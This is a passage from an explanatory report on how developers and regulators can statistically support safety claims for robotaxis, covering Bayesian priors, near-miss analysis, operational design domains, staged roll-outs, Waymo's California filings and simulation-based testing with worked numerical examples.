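Setting this to 0.95 gives n = ln(19 × 0.1 / 0.9) / (p − ε), or 69 million miles. That is a quarter of RAND's 275 million, but the Bayesian confidence is a probability that the claim is true, while RAND's describes how often a bad fleet would pass. For the robotaxi company, 90 per cent prior confidence in a rate of 0.1 would cut the crash-free distance from 3.0 million miles to 0.83 million.

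The reduction in miles comes entirely from the assessor's prior confidence that the vehicle meets the goal. Zhao and colleagues find that the required distance rises to 476 million miles if that confidence is only 10 per cent. By the same formula, 50 per cent confidence requires 273 million miles, almost the same as RAND's figure. At 95 per cent, no miles are needed, because the assessor already believed the conclusion.

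After a single death, the worst prior moves its 90 per cent from ε down to 10⁻¹⁵, because a death is least likely if the vehicle is nearly perfect. Supporting a limit of 4.12 × 10⁻⁹ then takes 3.9 billion miles under this method and about 1.15 billion under the chi-square formula. The assumed floor of 10⁻¹⁵, which hardly mattered before the death, now strongly affects the answer.

The least favourable prior also depends on which measure is being estimated. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) warn that an assessor who finds the least favourable prior for one measure, such as confidence in a limit, and reuses it for another, such as the expected death rate, will get an answer that is too optimistic.

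The 2019 paper suggests that the 90 per cent could come from a separate safety monitor, simple enough for engineers to verify by conventional methods, that stops the car when the main software errs. Simulation and the record of similar products could also help, but a record has to be long to count for much. If a method has succeeded in all n earlier projects, and the assessor knew nothing about it beforehand, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability that it succeeds next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Reaching 90 per cent therefore takes eight successes out of eight. No company has eight earlier robotaxis, each shown to be a hundred times safer than human drivers. Zhao and colleagues accept that finding support for priors strong enough for the safety levels people want remains an unsolved problem.

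Strigini's *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs* later proposed a more modest use of the method. The developer estimates how likely the fleet is to avoid a serious accident over its next stretch of operation, rather than trying to prove a tiny lifetime rate. If the developer starts with 90 per cent confidence that such accidents are extremely rare, a year of operation without one gives a probability of about 94 per cent of completing five more vehicle-years without one for each vehicle-year driven. One car's record could thus justify operating five cars, and their record could justify a larger fleet. Expanding in this way limits how many people are exposed to risk if the developer's prior confidence is mistaken, but it does not establish the accident rate that the developer claims.

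### What every figure takes for granted

The formulas above give exact answers only if several assumptions hold. The table uses invented examples of these assumptions failing to show how much each could matter to the robotaxi company after 3 million miles without a recorded injury crash.

| Assumption | How it could fail | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes are independent, at a constant rate | One fault affects several cars, so crashes come in pairs | A fleet with a true rate of 1 has a 22% chance of passing, not 5% |
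| The software stays the same | The company installs a new version after every million miles | The current version has 1 million miles, which support only "at most 3 per million" |
| The test miles resemble the service | The centre, with 4 crashes per million miles against 0.5 elsewhere, makes up 5% of test miles and 20% of service miles | The rate is about 0.7 in testing and 1.2 in service |
| The company counts every injury crash | Its records miss one in three | The miles support "at most 1.5", not "at most 1" |

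Software is the hardest of these to hold constant. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a reply to a question about the RAND paper on an engineers' mailing list, Koopman (2025) pointed out that every software update potentially invalidates earlier experience, as does every change in the surroundings, and that updates come perhaps weekly. Discarding all earlier miles after a small update seems excessive, but keeping them all assumes that the update did no harm. The next section discusses how much of the old evidence a company can keep.

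It is also difficult to count the crashes a car would have on its own, because most test cars carry a trained driver who takes over when a crash looks likely. The number of actual crashes depends on that driver's skill as well as the car's, so developers reconstruct what would have happened without the takeover.

Even a complete count of failures is not always enough. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that can fail by intervening unnecessarily or by missing a real danger. Some logs record that the monitor failed but not in which way. Salako and Muhammad show that even a conservative Bayesian method can give dangerously optimistic results when applied to such a log.

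### Can near misses stand in for crashes?

Crashes are rare, so developers would like to learn from more frequent events, such as disengagements, in which a test driver takes over from the car. Zhao and colleagues fitted models of software improvement to 528 disengagements that Waymo reported over 51 months, and estimated a typical distance of about 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next one. They consider such forecasts useful for planning tests but unsuitable for claims about safety. If the latest update made the car worse, a forecast from past trends will not reflect this until the car fails again. Disengagements may also become rarer because drivers trust the car more and intervene too late.

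Near misses have a closer physical connection with crashes. The most common measure is time to collision, the time until two road users would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction. A taxi 10 metres behind another car and closing at 5 metres per second has a time to collision of 2 seconds. For crossing paths, researchers often use post-encroachment time, the time between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026), a review of 56 sources by Salah, Li and Wang, found that no single measure suits every kind of conflict. Simple time to collision works for cars following one another, while post-encroachment time works for crossings but can be measured only after the event.

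A count of near misses is not yet a crash rate. Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large or small observations, offers a way to get from one to the other without using crash records. Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026), in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, use a common version called peaks over threshold. The analyst keeps only the closest encounters, say those with a time to collision below 1.5 seconds, and fits a curve called the generalised Pareto distribution to how far each one falls below that threshold. A crash corresponds to a time of zero. The curve therefore gives the chance that an encounter below the threshold ends in a crash:

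R = (1 + ξd/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where d is the distance from the threshold to zero (here 1.5 seconds), σ describes how spread out the encounters are, and ξ describes the shape of the curve's tail. Multiplying R by the number of such encounters per million miles gives a crash rate.

The method extends the curve beyond the data, so the result depends strongly on the shape of the tail. Suppose the taxis have 200 encounters below 1.5 seconds per million miles, with σ = 0.4. If ξ is −0.2, the formula predicts 0.2 crashes per million miles. If ξ is −0.1, it predicts 1.8. A company with few close encounters might well be unable to tell these two values apart, although only one fits its claim. It would still have to estimate how many of the crashes injure someone.

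Some evidence suggests that the method works for human traffic. Liu and colleagues simulated five junctions with traffic lights in Leeds and compared the crash predictions with police-reported crashes from 2021 to 2023. When a machine-learning model trained on more than 1,000 hours of real traffic controlled the simulated drivers, the predictions based on near misses were consistent with the crash records. A standard simulator with simple driving rules and default settings gave no meaningful predictions. Predictions based on the crashes in the machine-learning simulation were also poor, which suggests that the model had learned to produce realistic near misses but not realistic crashes.

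Five junctions are a small sample, and the crash record at a single junction is a weak test of a prediction. Three crashes in three years are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.2 to 2.9 a year, so quite different predictions could agree with them. The study also concerned human drivers. An automated car might pass close to others with precise control and rarely hit them, or it might keep generous distances and then drive into an object it failed to detect. In the second case, there may be no near misses to warn the company, because the car either detects the object and stops in good time or does not detect it at all.

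Betschinske and colleagues assessed ten ways of reducing test driving, including Bayesian statistics, extreme value analysis and simulation, and found that none could fully replace it. They rated the validity of extreme value analysis from poor to good, depending on how engineers apply it. For the robotaxi company, near misses are most useful as an early warning. A sudden rise in them after an update is a reason to stop and investigate, even when the fleet has driven too few miles for the company to detect a change in its crash rate.

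## For which conditions and which software does the evidence hold?

A crash rate is measured with one version of the software, in one type of car, and in one mix of roads, weather and traffic. The robotaxi company will want to update its software, buy newer cars and open in a second city. To work out how much of its old evidence still counts after these changes, it needs an exact record of the conditions in which it collected that evidence.

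### Writing down the ODD

Developers write an ODD as a list of attributes with permitted values. ISO 34503 and the British specification PAS 1883, which the standards body BSI revised in 2025, provide a common vocabulary for the list, but the developer still has to choose the permitted values. Both documents group the attributes into scenery (such as road types and junctions), environmental conditions (such as weather and light) and dynamic elements (such as traffic and the vehicle's own speed).

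*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) considers the hazard of a self-parking car hitting a pedestrian and traces it back through the events that could cause it. The car could fail to detect the pedestrian because of fog, rain, sun angle or lighting, or fail to brake in time because of its speed or a wet surface. The paper then gives each condition a scale that an instrument can measure. For example, rain is light below 0.25 centimetres an hour and heavy from 0.77, and the densest grade of fog begins when visibility falls below 60 metres.

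They also use simulation runs to refine the limits automatically, but a person needs to check the results. One published rule excludes speeds above about 44 km/h, while another allows speeds above about 57 km/h in what appear to be the same light and visibility.

The ODDs that companies file with regulators can be much coarser. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026) to California's Public Utilities Commission defines an ODD that includes every type of road, every speed limit, every hour of the day, and all rain and fog. It excludes driverless operation when snow or ice has widely accumulated on the road, and a map sets its borders. Waymo may further restrict some or all of its cars at any time, for example around certain road features or in certain weather. The permitted ODD can therefore be wider than the one in which the cars drive. If a company kept its cars off steep streets in heavy rain,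 its crash record would contain no evidence about those conditions, even if its permit covered them.

### Noticing the edge and stopping

A car can easily check its position and the time against the ODD. Weather is harder to check because no sensor directly measures some dangerous conditions. Thin ice looks much like a wet road on camera, so the company may have to infer that there is ice from the temperature and recent rain, or withdraw the whole fleet when the forecast is bad.

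Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance propose feeding current measurements into a Bayesian network, a model of how conditions such as fog affect the probability that the car detects an object. The network estimates that probability and its uncertainty, which the car can use to adapt before it reaches a hard limit. Waymo describes a simpler adaptation, in which its cars tend to drive more slowly as fog thickens or rain gets heavier.

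When conditions fall outside the ODD, a driverless car has to reach a "minimal risk condition", a stable stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot continue. A taxi usually does this by pulling over in a safe place. If a trained driver is aboard, Waymo's system also alerts the driver, who can take over and continue the trip.

Pulling over takes time, so the limit has to leave a margin. Suppose a robotaxi cannot drive safely with less than 60 metres of visibility. If fog can cut visibility from 250 metres to 60 in two minutes, and finding a safe place to stop can take just as long, the taxi has to start looking for one when visibility falls to 250 metres. If it waits until 60, it will either drive for up to two minutes in conditions it cannot handle or stop in a traffic lane, where the next driver may not see it.

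### The same taxi in a wetter city

Suppose the taxis have 0.5 injury crashes per million miles on dry roads and 4 in rain. If a fraction r of their miles are in rain, their overall rate is

0.5(1 − r) + 4r = 0.5 + 3.5r

In the company's first city, 10 per cent of the miles are driven in rain, so the rate is 0.85 and the taxis meet the claim of at most 1. In a second city, where 40 per cent of the miles are driven in rain, the same taxis have a rate of 1.9 and fail to meet it. They meet the claim only where no more than one mile in seven, or about 14 per cent, is driven in rain.

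Human drivers also crash more in rain, so the benchmark needs the same adjustment. Suppose human drivers have 1.8 injury crashes per million miles in the dry and 3.8 in rain, which gives them an overall rate of 2.0 in the first city and 2.6 in the second. At 1.9, the taxis in the second city would still be safer than human drivers on average, but well short of twice as safe. Separating the rates by weather also reveals a problem in the first city, where the company meets its claim although its taxis are slightly more dangerous than human drivers in the rain.

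In practice the company would not know the two rates. If it drove 3 million miles in the first city without an injury crash, only 300,000 of those miles were in rain, which supports only an upper bound of 10 injury crashes per million miles in rain. In the worst case consistent with the record, all the crashes happen in rain, and the rate in the second city is 4 per million miles. Moving to a city with four times as much rain can therefore make the upper bound four times as high.

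The company could avoid the problem by excluding rain from its ODD. Its claim would then rest on the dry rate of 0.5, and it would need far fewer kinds of test. But in the second city it would give up 40 per cent of its miles, and passengers could not rely on the taxi to get them home. The taxis would also leave a narrower ODD more often. Whenever it rained unexpectedly, the whole fleet would have to find somewhere to stop, and any resulting crashes would count against the company's small allowance of 0.1 per million miles for excursions beyond the ODD.

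### Covering combinations of conditions

The coverage of an ODD is the share of its conditions that tests have sampled. Counting conditions one at a time overstates coverage, because a failure may need several together, such as low sun, rain and a crowd of pedestrians. Suppose the company distinguishes four kinds of weather, three of light, five types of road, four speed bands, three levels of traffic and three of pedestrian activity. That makes 2,160 combinations. Three million test miles spread evenly would give each combination about 1,400 miles, but ordinary driving puts most of the miles into a few common combinations and none into many others.

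A common compromise is to test every pair of values together at least once. In this example the company needs at least 20 tests, because the road types and speed bands alone make 20 pairs. The tests would include rain with low sun, and low sun with a crowd, but might never combine all three.

An ODD also doesn't specify what the car has to do in the listed conditions. Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado (2026), in *From Operational Design Domain to Action*, list 21 behaviours for motorways, city streets and freight hubs, and combine them with ODD conditions to produce families of test scenarios. For example, "change lanes" becomes a lane change in rain at 105 km/h with a target gap of 2 seconds, which a car can pass or fail. A developer who records which combinations have been tested can see gaps, such as untested left turns across oncoming traffic in fog. Shinde and colleagues call their list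 illustrative and leave a numerical coverage score to later work.

Another approach divides the ODD into small pieces called micro-ODDs and tests each one thoroughly before moving to the next. *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes* (Schäfer and Cichon, 2025) applied this approach to a simulated shunting locomotive in a Munich rail yard. The study covered one route, divided into four sections, in clear weather around midday. It ran 56 tests, using cubes with edges from 0.5 to 3 metres, placed on or beside the track, in place of modelled people, animals and wagons.

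The locomotive's software detected the smaller cubes but missed those of 2.5 and 3 metres. A team that tested only small obstacles because they seem harder to see would not have found this fault. The software also braked for cubes on a neighbouring track because its map described the curves too crudely. The study shows that testing in a very small ODD can still expose serious faults, but it covers one route, and combining many such ODDs to cover a city would bring back the problem of combinations.

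Developers can also work backwards from recorded data. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, treat each recorded condition as a point xᵢ and measure how close a new condition x is to it:

αᵢ(x) = exp(−½ (x − xᵢ)ᵀ Σᵢ⁻¹ (x − xᵢ))

Here Σᵢ sets how far the influence of the recorded point extends along each attribute. The score is 1 at the point itself and approaches 0 far away. They combine the scores from all N points as

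α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x))(1 − α₂(x)) … (1 − α_N(x))

and count x as inside the ODD if α(x) reaches a threshold. A condition one kernel width from a single recorded point scores 0.61, and one at that distance from two points scores 0.85.

The method was tested on two aircraft collision-avoidance systems whose true operational design domains (ODDs) were known. More than 99 per cent of the conditions it accepted were inside the true ODD. However, it accepted only about 59 to 63 per cent of the true ODD for the vertical system and 46 to 66 per cent for the horizontal one, depending on the threshold, because the recorded flights had not covered the rest.

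The usual alternative is a convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains all the data. If a company had tested at low speed in the dark and at high speed in daylight, its hull would include medium speed at dusk, even if it had never driven in those conditions. The hull wrongly accepted 55 per cent of the points in a region that Christensen and colleagues had deliberately excluded, against 4 per cent for their method. A car could use a falling score as a warning that it is entering unfamiliar conditions. But the score measures only familiarity, as Christensen and colleagues acknowledge, so heavy rain will be inside the ODD if the taxis have driven in it often, even if they have driven badly.

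### Taking old evidence to a new place

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) observe in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* that, after a change, companies often either reuse all their old evidence or discard it. The paper uses conservative Bayesian inference to find an approach between the two.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues give the example of a car that has driven in a city in winter and will now drive there in summer. The assessor is 80 per cent confident that the car fails in at most one scenario in 10,000 in each season, and 90 per cent confident that it is no worse in summer than in winter. The second belief rests on weather and traffic data in which 14 per cent of winter scenarios and 9 per cent of summer ones are adverse. The assessor wants to support the claim that the car fails in at most one summer scenario in 1,000. They calculate that 1,000 winter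 scenarios without a failure replace about 120 summer ones. Further winter driving adds less and less support, because it cannot remove the doubt about whether the car is no worse in summer.

An exchange rate of about eight to one is modest for a move to easier conditions in the same city. The robotaxi company could use the method to move from a wet city to a dry one but not the reverse, because it has no grounds for believing that the wet city is no worse than the dry one.

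### Changing the software or the car

After an update, engineers use regression testing, which repeats old tests to check that whatever worked before still works. It's good at catching the return of a known fault, but it cannot show that the old crash rate still applies. Suppose the new software passes all 5,000 of the company's simulated scenarios. If these were a random sample of the difficult situations that the taxis meet, and the taxis met 10,000 of them per million miles, the result would support only a claim of at most 6 failures per million miles. The scenarios are not a random sample, however, because engineers collected many of them after earlier versions failed there, and then adjusted the software until it passed.

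| Change | What usually carries over | What the company has to renew |
|---|---|---|
| New software | Tests of brakes and sensor hardware, weather and traffic records | Simulation and track results, crash rate |
| New sensors or vehicle | Maps, traffic records, part of the hazard analysis | Braking and blind-spot tests, every result that depends on what the sensors detect |
| New city | Hardware tests, results for conditions that both cities share | Exposure to each condition, human benchmark, checks of local traffic rules, crash rate |

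To find out which evidence a change affects, engineers need to know what each piece depends on. *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (2014) proposes attaching this information to the safety argument so that a program can flag suspect evidence. Programmers already use a similar tool to find which files to rebuild after a change. If the company replaced its cameras, the program would flag the pedestrian-detection tests but not the tyre tests. It would miss any dependency that nobody had recorded. For example, the result of a braking test might depend on when the camera first detected the obstacle.

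If the company can show that an update did no harm, it can treat the old miles as though the new version had driven them. But if it releases an update every two weeks and is 99 per cent confident that each did no harm, after a year it can be only 77 per cent confident that none of the 26 did harm, assuming that the doubts about the updates are independent. According to Loba and colleagues, the safety argument should also support the claim that the product will stay safe over future releases. Because those releases do not exist yet, the evidence for that claim concerns how the company assesses and tests changes.

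### Do safe miles justify the next stage?

Companies usually start with a few vehicles and add more as safe miles accumulate. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, worked out when this is justified. Let P be the assessor's prior probability that the driving system has no fault that could cause a mishap, and x the chance that a faulty system would have survived the operation so far. The probability of surviving a further period k times as long is then

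(P + (1 − P)x^(k+1)) / (P + (1 − P)x)

The assessor does not know x and so uses the value that makes the result lowest. For P = 0.9 and k = 5, that value is about 0.69, which gives the 94 per cent mentioned in the previous section. The fault that lowers the result most therefore has a 69 per cent chance of having stayed hidden so far, but only a 16 per cent chance of staying hidden through the next period.

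A developer with lower prior confidence, P, can justify less further operation. To be 95 per cent confident of no mishap, a developer with P = 0.92 can plan for five times as much operation as it has completed, but one with P = 0.5 can plan for only a fifth of what it has completed. A growing fleet also reaches this limit sooner. If new vehicles enter service at a constant rate, total operation grows with the square of time. A limit of k times past operation then lasts √(k + 1) − 1 times as long as the past period, instead of k times as long. For k = 5, a year of safe operation covers about 17 months instead of five years.

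Bishop and colleagues give an example for road vehicles with k = 3 and a required confidence of 90 per cent. One test car drives for a month, then three cars for a month, then nine for a month. After these 13 vehicle-months without a mishap, the nine cars may continue for another 4.3 months. The calculation assumes that neither the vehicle nor its use changes, and a single mishap removes all the confidence gained. They consider the method well suited to vehicles doing fixed tasks in a mine or factory, but for cars on public roads they recommend it only for the early period, between upgrades.

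Koopman objected to this kind of reasoning in a talk, *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022). He argued that bootstrapping from test miles, including the "probably perfect" version that starts from a high P, exposes other road users to undue risk. His outline for the talk, *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022), concludes that testing for safety without a driver is unsafe, even when done in stages.

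The numbers give his objection some force. At 10,000 kilometres a month, the 13 vehicle-months come to about 81,000 miles. A fleet with 10 injury crashes per million miles, five times the human rate in the robotaxi's city, would have a 45 per cent chance of driving that far without one. The clean record therefore does little to expose a dangerous fleet, and most of the confidence comes from P. Strigini (2025) shows how much a wrong P could matter. If a developer is 90 per cent sure that the risk of a mishap is 10⁻⁷ per mission, but it might otherwise be 10⁻², the risk to plan for is

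0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻² ≈ 10⁻³

or 10,000 times the claimed figure.

Bishop and colleagues would agree that P has to come from somewhere else. They point out that nobody would start even small-scale operation without prior confidence, and that their method does not produce that confidence. They disagree with Koopman about whether it is acceptable to expose the public to the remaining doubt while evidence is being collected. Koopman suggests bootstrapping on the safety case instead. For the robotaxi company, this could mean completing the argument for driverless operation in one district before removing the drivers there, then using service data to check the argument's claims before extending it to the next district. The formula would still help the company decide how fast to grow, but it could not justify starting driverless operation.

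### Limiting exposure while evidence accumulates

Phased roll-outs and mileage caps limit how many people a mistake can hurt. Suppose an update raises the taxis' true rate from 0.5 to 10 injury crashes per million miles. If all 100 taxis use it for four weeks, they drive about 385,000 miles and have nearly 4 injury crashes on average. If only five use it, they have 0.2 on average. However, those five have an 83 per cent chance of finishing the four weeks without an injury crash, and the company may then install the faulty version on the other 95.

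Every cap involves this trade-off, because ruling out a given crash rate takes the same total distance with five cars as with a hundred. Small stages therefore help most when the company can notice a fault without a crash, for example from near misses or passengers' complaints, and stop the roll-out. In his talk, Koopman makes the same objection to phased releases of updates, because the public still does the testing.

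Stages also complicate the records. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that several versions may be in operation at once and that the developer needs to ensure they interact safely. The company also has to record the software version with every mile, or it will count the old version's driving as evidence for the new one. Such a record can be as specific as Salako and Muhammad's example, which is limited to dry daytime driving at city junctions with traffic lights, at 10 to 15 metres per second, on software version 5.2.

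Regulators can also impose stages. The *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework*, proposed by San Francisco's county transport authority (SFCTA), would let regulators place a company on provisional status or return it to an earlier stage. They may need to move a company back because a fault may become visible only after the fleet has grown.

### Waymo's expansion in California

Waymo's recent expansion in California is an example of what a company may have to submit when its ODD or vehicle changes. On 21 November 2025 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles approved a larger ODD for Waymo's driverless service, including San Diego and Sacramento, and a new vehicle, the Ojai. To carry paying passengers there, Waymo also needed the Public Utilities Commission to approve an updated passenger safety plan. Its application, made in January 2026, included the written ODD with maps of the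 added territory, evidence of the department's approval and the revised plan. The plan's changes covered the new vehicle's appearance and features, training for emergency services and replacement rides after an interrupted trip.

Apart from the map, the ODD was the one approved in March 2025, and it applied to both the Ojai and the older Jaguar. Waymo stated that its technology had proved "highly transferable to new environments" and that the company completes a validation process before driving without a human in any new area. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025), the company applies the same kind of analysis to major software updates and new vehicles as it did to its original service.

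The application letter and the ODD statement describe this process but don't give its results for Sacramento or San Diego. As evidence of safety, the letter cites comparisons with human drivers in places where Waymo already operated. Those comparisons support the claim that the system drives well in general, but a reader would need local results to judge how well it drives in conditions such as the Sacramento Valley's dense winter ground fog, which the written ODD permits.

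## How can simulation and track tests supply the missing evidence?

Simulation lets a company test how its cars drive in dense fog without waiting for a foggy winter. MITRE's *Advancing the Use of Simulation in ADS Safety Assurance* (2024), from an American non-profit research organisation, lists the advantages of simulation, which costs little, runs at computer speed and can include situations too risky to stage in the real world. Track tests stage some of the same situations with a real car and soft dummies. Both could help the robotaxi company fill gaps in the evidence from its road miles, such as driving in rain. But neither directly measures the rate of injury crashes per million miles, so the company has to work out what its test results imply about that rate.

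### From scenarios to a crash rate

A scenario is a short sequence of events on the road, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) describes how a developer can use a collection of scenarios to estimate risk. Some scenarios come from recordings of everyday driving, which show how often something happens but contain few dangerous events. Others come from crash databases, which contain the dangerous events but not the many similar encounters that ended well. Experts can add dangers they think of, though they may not know how common those are. No single organisation has recorded enough driving to cover everything a car may meet, so European research projects are linking separate databases to let developers search them together.

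Next, the developer describes each scenario with quantities that can vary. For the pedestrian, these might be the taxi's speed, the pedestrian's speed, and the distance between them when the pedestrian comes into view. Recordings supply the range of each quantity and how often each value occurs. The developer has to sample the values together because they depend on one another. If taxis drive slowly in streets lined with vans, where pedestrians come into view at short distances, a simulator that picks speed and distance separately will combine high speeds with short distances in ways that never happen on real roads.

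The developer then runs the driving software through many versions of the scenario and scores each run. To support a claim about injuries, the score has to include the speed of any impact, from which the developer can estimate the chance that someone is hurt. Finally, the developer adds up the results for all the scenarios:

injury crashes per million miles = Σ fₛ × pₛ × hₛ

where fₛ is how often the taxis meet scenario s per million miles, pₛ is the chance that such an encounter ends in a crash, and hₛ is the chance that the crash injures someone. The table gives invented results for the robotaxi company.

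| Scenario | Encounters per million miles | Chance of a crash | Chance that a crash injures someone | Injury crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead brakes hard | 2,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 25% | 0.05 |
| Car crosses the taxi's path | 500 | 1 in 1,000 | 40% | 0.20 |
| Pedestrian steps out from behind a van | 20 | 1 in 100 | 90% | 0.18 |

The total is 0.43, which leaves 0.27 of the company's allowance of 0.7 for all other scenarios in ordinary driving combined. The company needs evidence that these add no more than that. Simulation can provide only part of this evidence, because the company can simulate only scenarios that someone has thought of.

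Many test reports give only a pass rate, which leaves out the weights fₛ and hₛ. If the company runs each of the three scenarios 10,000 times, it should expect about 111 crashes, a pass rate of 99.63 per cent. An update that halves the chance of hitting the pedestrian but makes the taxi ten times as likely to run into a braking car would reduce the expected number of crashes to 70 and raise the pass rate to 99.77 per cent. But it would also raise the expected rate of injury crashes from 0.43 to 0.79 per million miles, because cars brake hard in front of the taxis a hundred times as often as pedestrians step out from behind vans.

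The choice of test cases can also change how a system scores. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (2025) compared how four driving programs performed on a public benchmark, the Carla Leaderboard, and in a set of situations designed to be critical. The two evaluations differed significantly, partly because they used different criteria to generate test cases.

### Spending the runs on dangerous cases

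Even a fast simulator wastes most of its time if it imitates ordinary traffic, in which almost nothing happens. Importance sampling is a statistical method that makes dangerous encounters more common in the test and then corrects for having done so. Let x stand for all the details of an encounter, p(x) for its probability in real traffic and q(x) for its probability in the test. After n runs, the estimated chance of a crash is

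(1/n) Σ I(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where I(xᵢ) is 1 if run i ends in a crash and 0 if it does not. The ratio p/q is the weight of the run. A crash in a type of encounter that the test has made 500 times as common counts for only one five-hundredth of a crash.

Suppose that in 1 of every 1,000 encounters where a car brakes hard ahead of the taxi, that car has just squeezed into the gap in front, and the taxi then crashes 10 per cent of the time. In the other 999 it never crashes. The overall chance of a crash is 1 in 10,000, as in the table. If the company simulated 10,000 encounters in the same proportions as in traffic, it would see one crash on average and would have a 37 per cent chance of seeing none.

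Instead, the company runs 1,000 encounters and makes half of them the squeezed-in kind. It sees about 50 crashes, each with a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is 50 × 0.002/1,000 = 0.0001, which is correct. The standard error is about 14 per cent of the estimate. Ordinary sampling would need about 530,000 runs, or 530 times as many, to be as precise.

The gain depends on knowing in advance which encounters are dangerous. Suppose low sun sometimes blinds the camera, so that the taxi also crashes in 2 of every 10,000 encounters that the company thought harmless. The true chance of a crash is then about 3 in 10,000. The company's 500 runs of "harmless" encounters have only a 10 per cent chance of including such a crash. If they don't include one, the estimate is about a third of the true value, and the calculated error doesn't reflect the shortfall. If they include one, its weight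 of about 2 raises the estimate to seven times the true value. The method is unbiased, meaning that these errors would average out over many repetitions of the whole test, but the company will run the test only once.

In the best-known early demonstration for driving, published in *Nature* in 2023, Shuo Feng and colleagues trained simulated drivers to make dangerous moves when those moves mattered. They left out of the training data the long stretches in which no crash was possible. They then evaluated a real car on test tracks among simulated vehicles and reported that the method made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. A 10,000-fold speed-up would cut the robotaxi company's 3 million miles to 300. However, the speed-up removes only the random error from having too few runs. If simulated vehicles cut in front of the car half as often as real ones do, the company's estimate will be wrong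 no matter how many tests it runs.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) uses the same approach and gives a rule for choosing the dangerous moves. The criticality of a move by another vehicle is

P(move | situation) × P(crash | situation, move)

The first factor comes from a model of natural traffic. The second comes from a calibrated model of human driving, used in place of the automated car because nobody yet knows where the car will fail. The test then changes the behaviour of one vehicle and lets the others drive naturally.

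This method is weak because it relies on the human stand-in. If the taxi fails in an encounter that a human would handle, such as the one with the person carrying a mattress, the rule rates the encounter as harmless and the test seldom includes it. This is the same as the low-sun problem. A developer can reduce it by reserving some runs for natural traffic and by updating the stand-in when the taxi fails unexpectedly.

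Trials of the method have so far used a much less capable system than a commercial robotaxi. Autoware Universe, an open-source Level 4 system, passed only 6 of 14 basic scenarios and crashed about 3 times per 1,000 simulated miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. Ordinary simulation would show such a high crash rate within a few thousand miles, so the trials are weak evidence that the method would work for a taxi that crashes once in a million miles.

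Other methods only look for failures. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) starts from real crashes and varies the details, using earlier results to decide what to try next. It sorts the runs by how close the vehicles came to colliding, from an actual crash to a time to collision that never fell below 2 seconds. This kind of search helps engineers fix the software. But the share of runs that end in a crash depends on how well the search works, so a better search would make the same car look less safe.

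### Replaying an event with a different driver

In counterfactual simulation, engineers replay a recorded event with one thing changed to see what would have happened. In the version used in *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios*, the simulator first reproduces the recorded motion and brings the automated car to a chosen position. The driving software then takes over, while the other vehicle continues along its recorded path. At the end, the simulator reports whether the two vehicles collided.

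Developers use simulation to identify crashes that test drivers prevented. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) reports 47 collisions and minor contacts, 29 of which occurred only when Waymo simulated what its car would have done if the driver had not taken over. In one simulated collision, a lorry failed to stop at a stop sign, and Waymo's car braked fully, slowing from 44 to 31 mph. In two others, the crossing vehicle was hidden until shortly before the collision. The simulations may be wrong about the other driver, who might have braked or swerved if the test driver had not acted first.

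Waymo also used the method on crashes involving human drivers. In a 2021 study, John Scanlon and colleagues at the company reconstructed 72 fatal crashes that happened in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017, and simulated them with Waymo's software in place of one of the drivers. In 52 of the 91 simulations, the software replaced the driver who started the conflict, and it avoided every crash. In the other 39, it replaced the driver who had to respond. It avoided 32 of these crashes, made 4 less severe, and made no difference in 3, in which another vehicle struck the car from behind.

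A car that keeps to the speed limit and stops at red lights will avoid many such crashes without special skill, so the 52 out of 52 is weaker evidence of skill than the 32 out of 39. But with only 39 crashes in the second group, the true share could be from about two-thirds to just over nine-tenths.

The method's main limitation is that it can show crashes the software would prevent but not crashes it would add, and a larger sample would not fix this. If the robotaxi company's software avoided 75 per cent of human injury crashes, the rate would fall from 2 to 0.5 per million miles. If it also had 0.6 crashes per million miles of kinds that human drivers rarely have, its true rate would be 1.1 and the company's claim would be false. None of those additional crashes would be in a database of human drivers' crashes.

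A high share of avoided crashes also needs something to compare it with, since an alert human might have avoided them too. Waymo built a model of such a driver, called NIEON, who is not impaired and always has eyes on the conflict. According to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), the company fitted the model's response times to human drivers who were looking at the road when a conflict began. The response time follows a straight line:

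response time = a + b × ramp-up time

The ramp-up time is how long the danger takes to become clear. It is short if another car swerves suddenly and longer if it drifts across the line. For example, with invented values of 0.5 seconds for a and 0.6 for b, the model takes 1.1 seconds to respond to a danger that builds up over one second.

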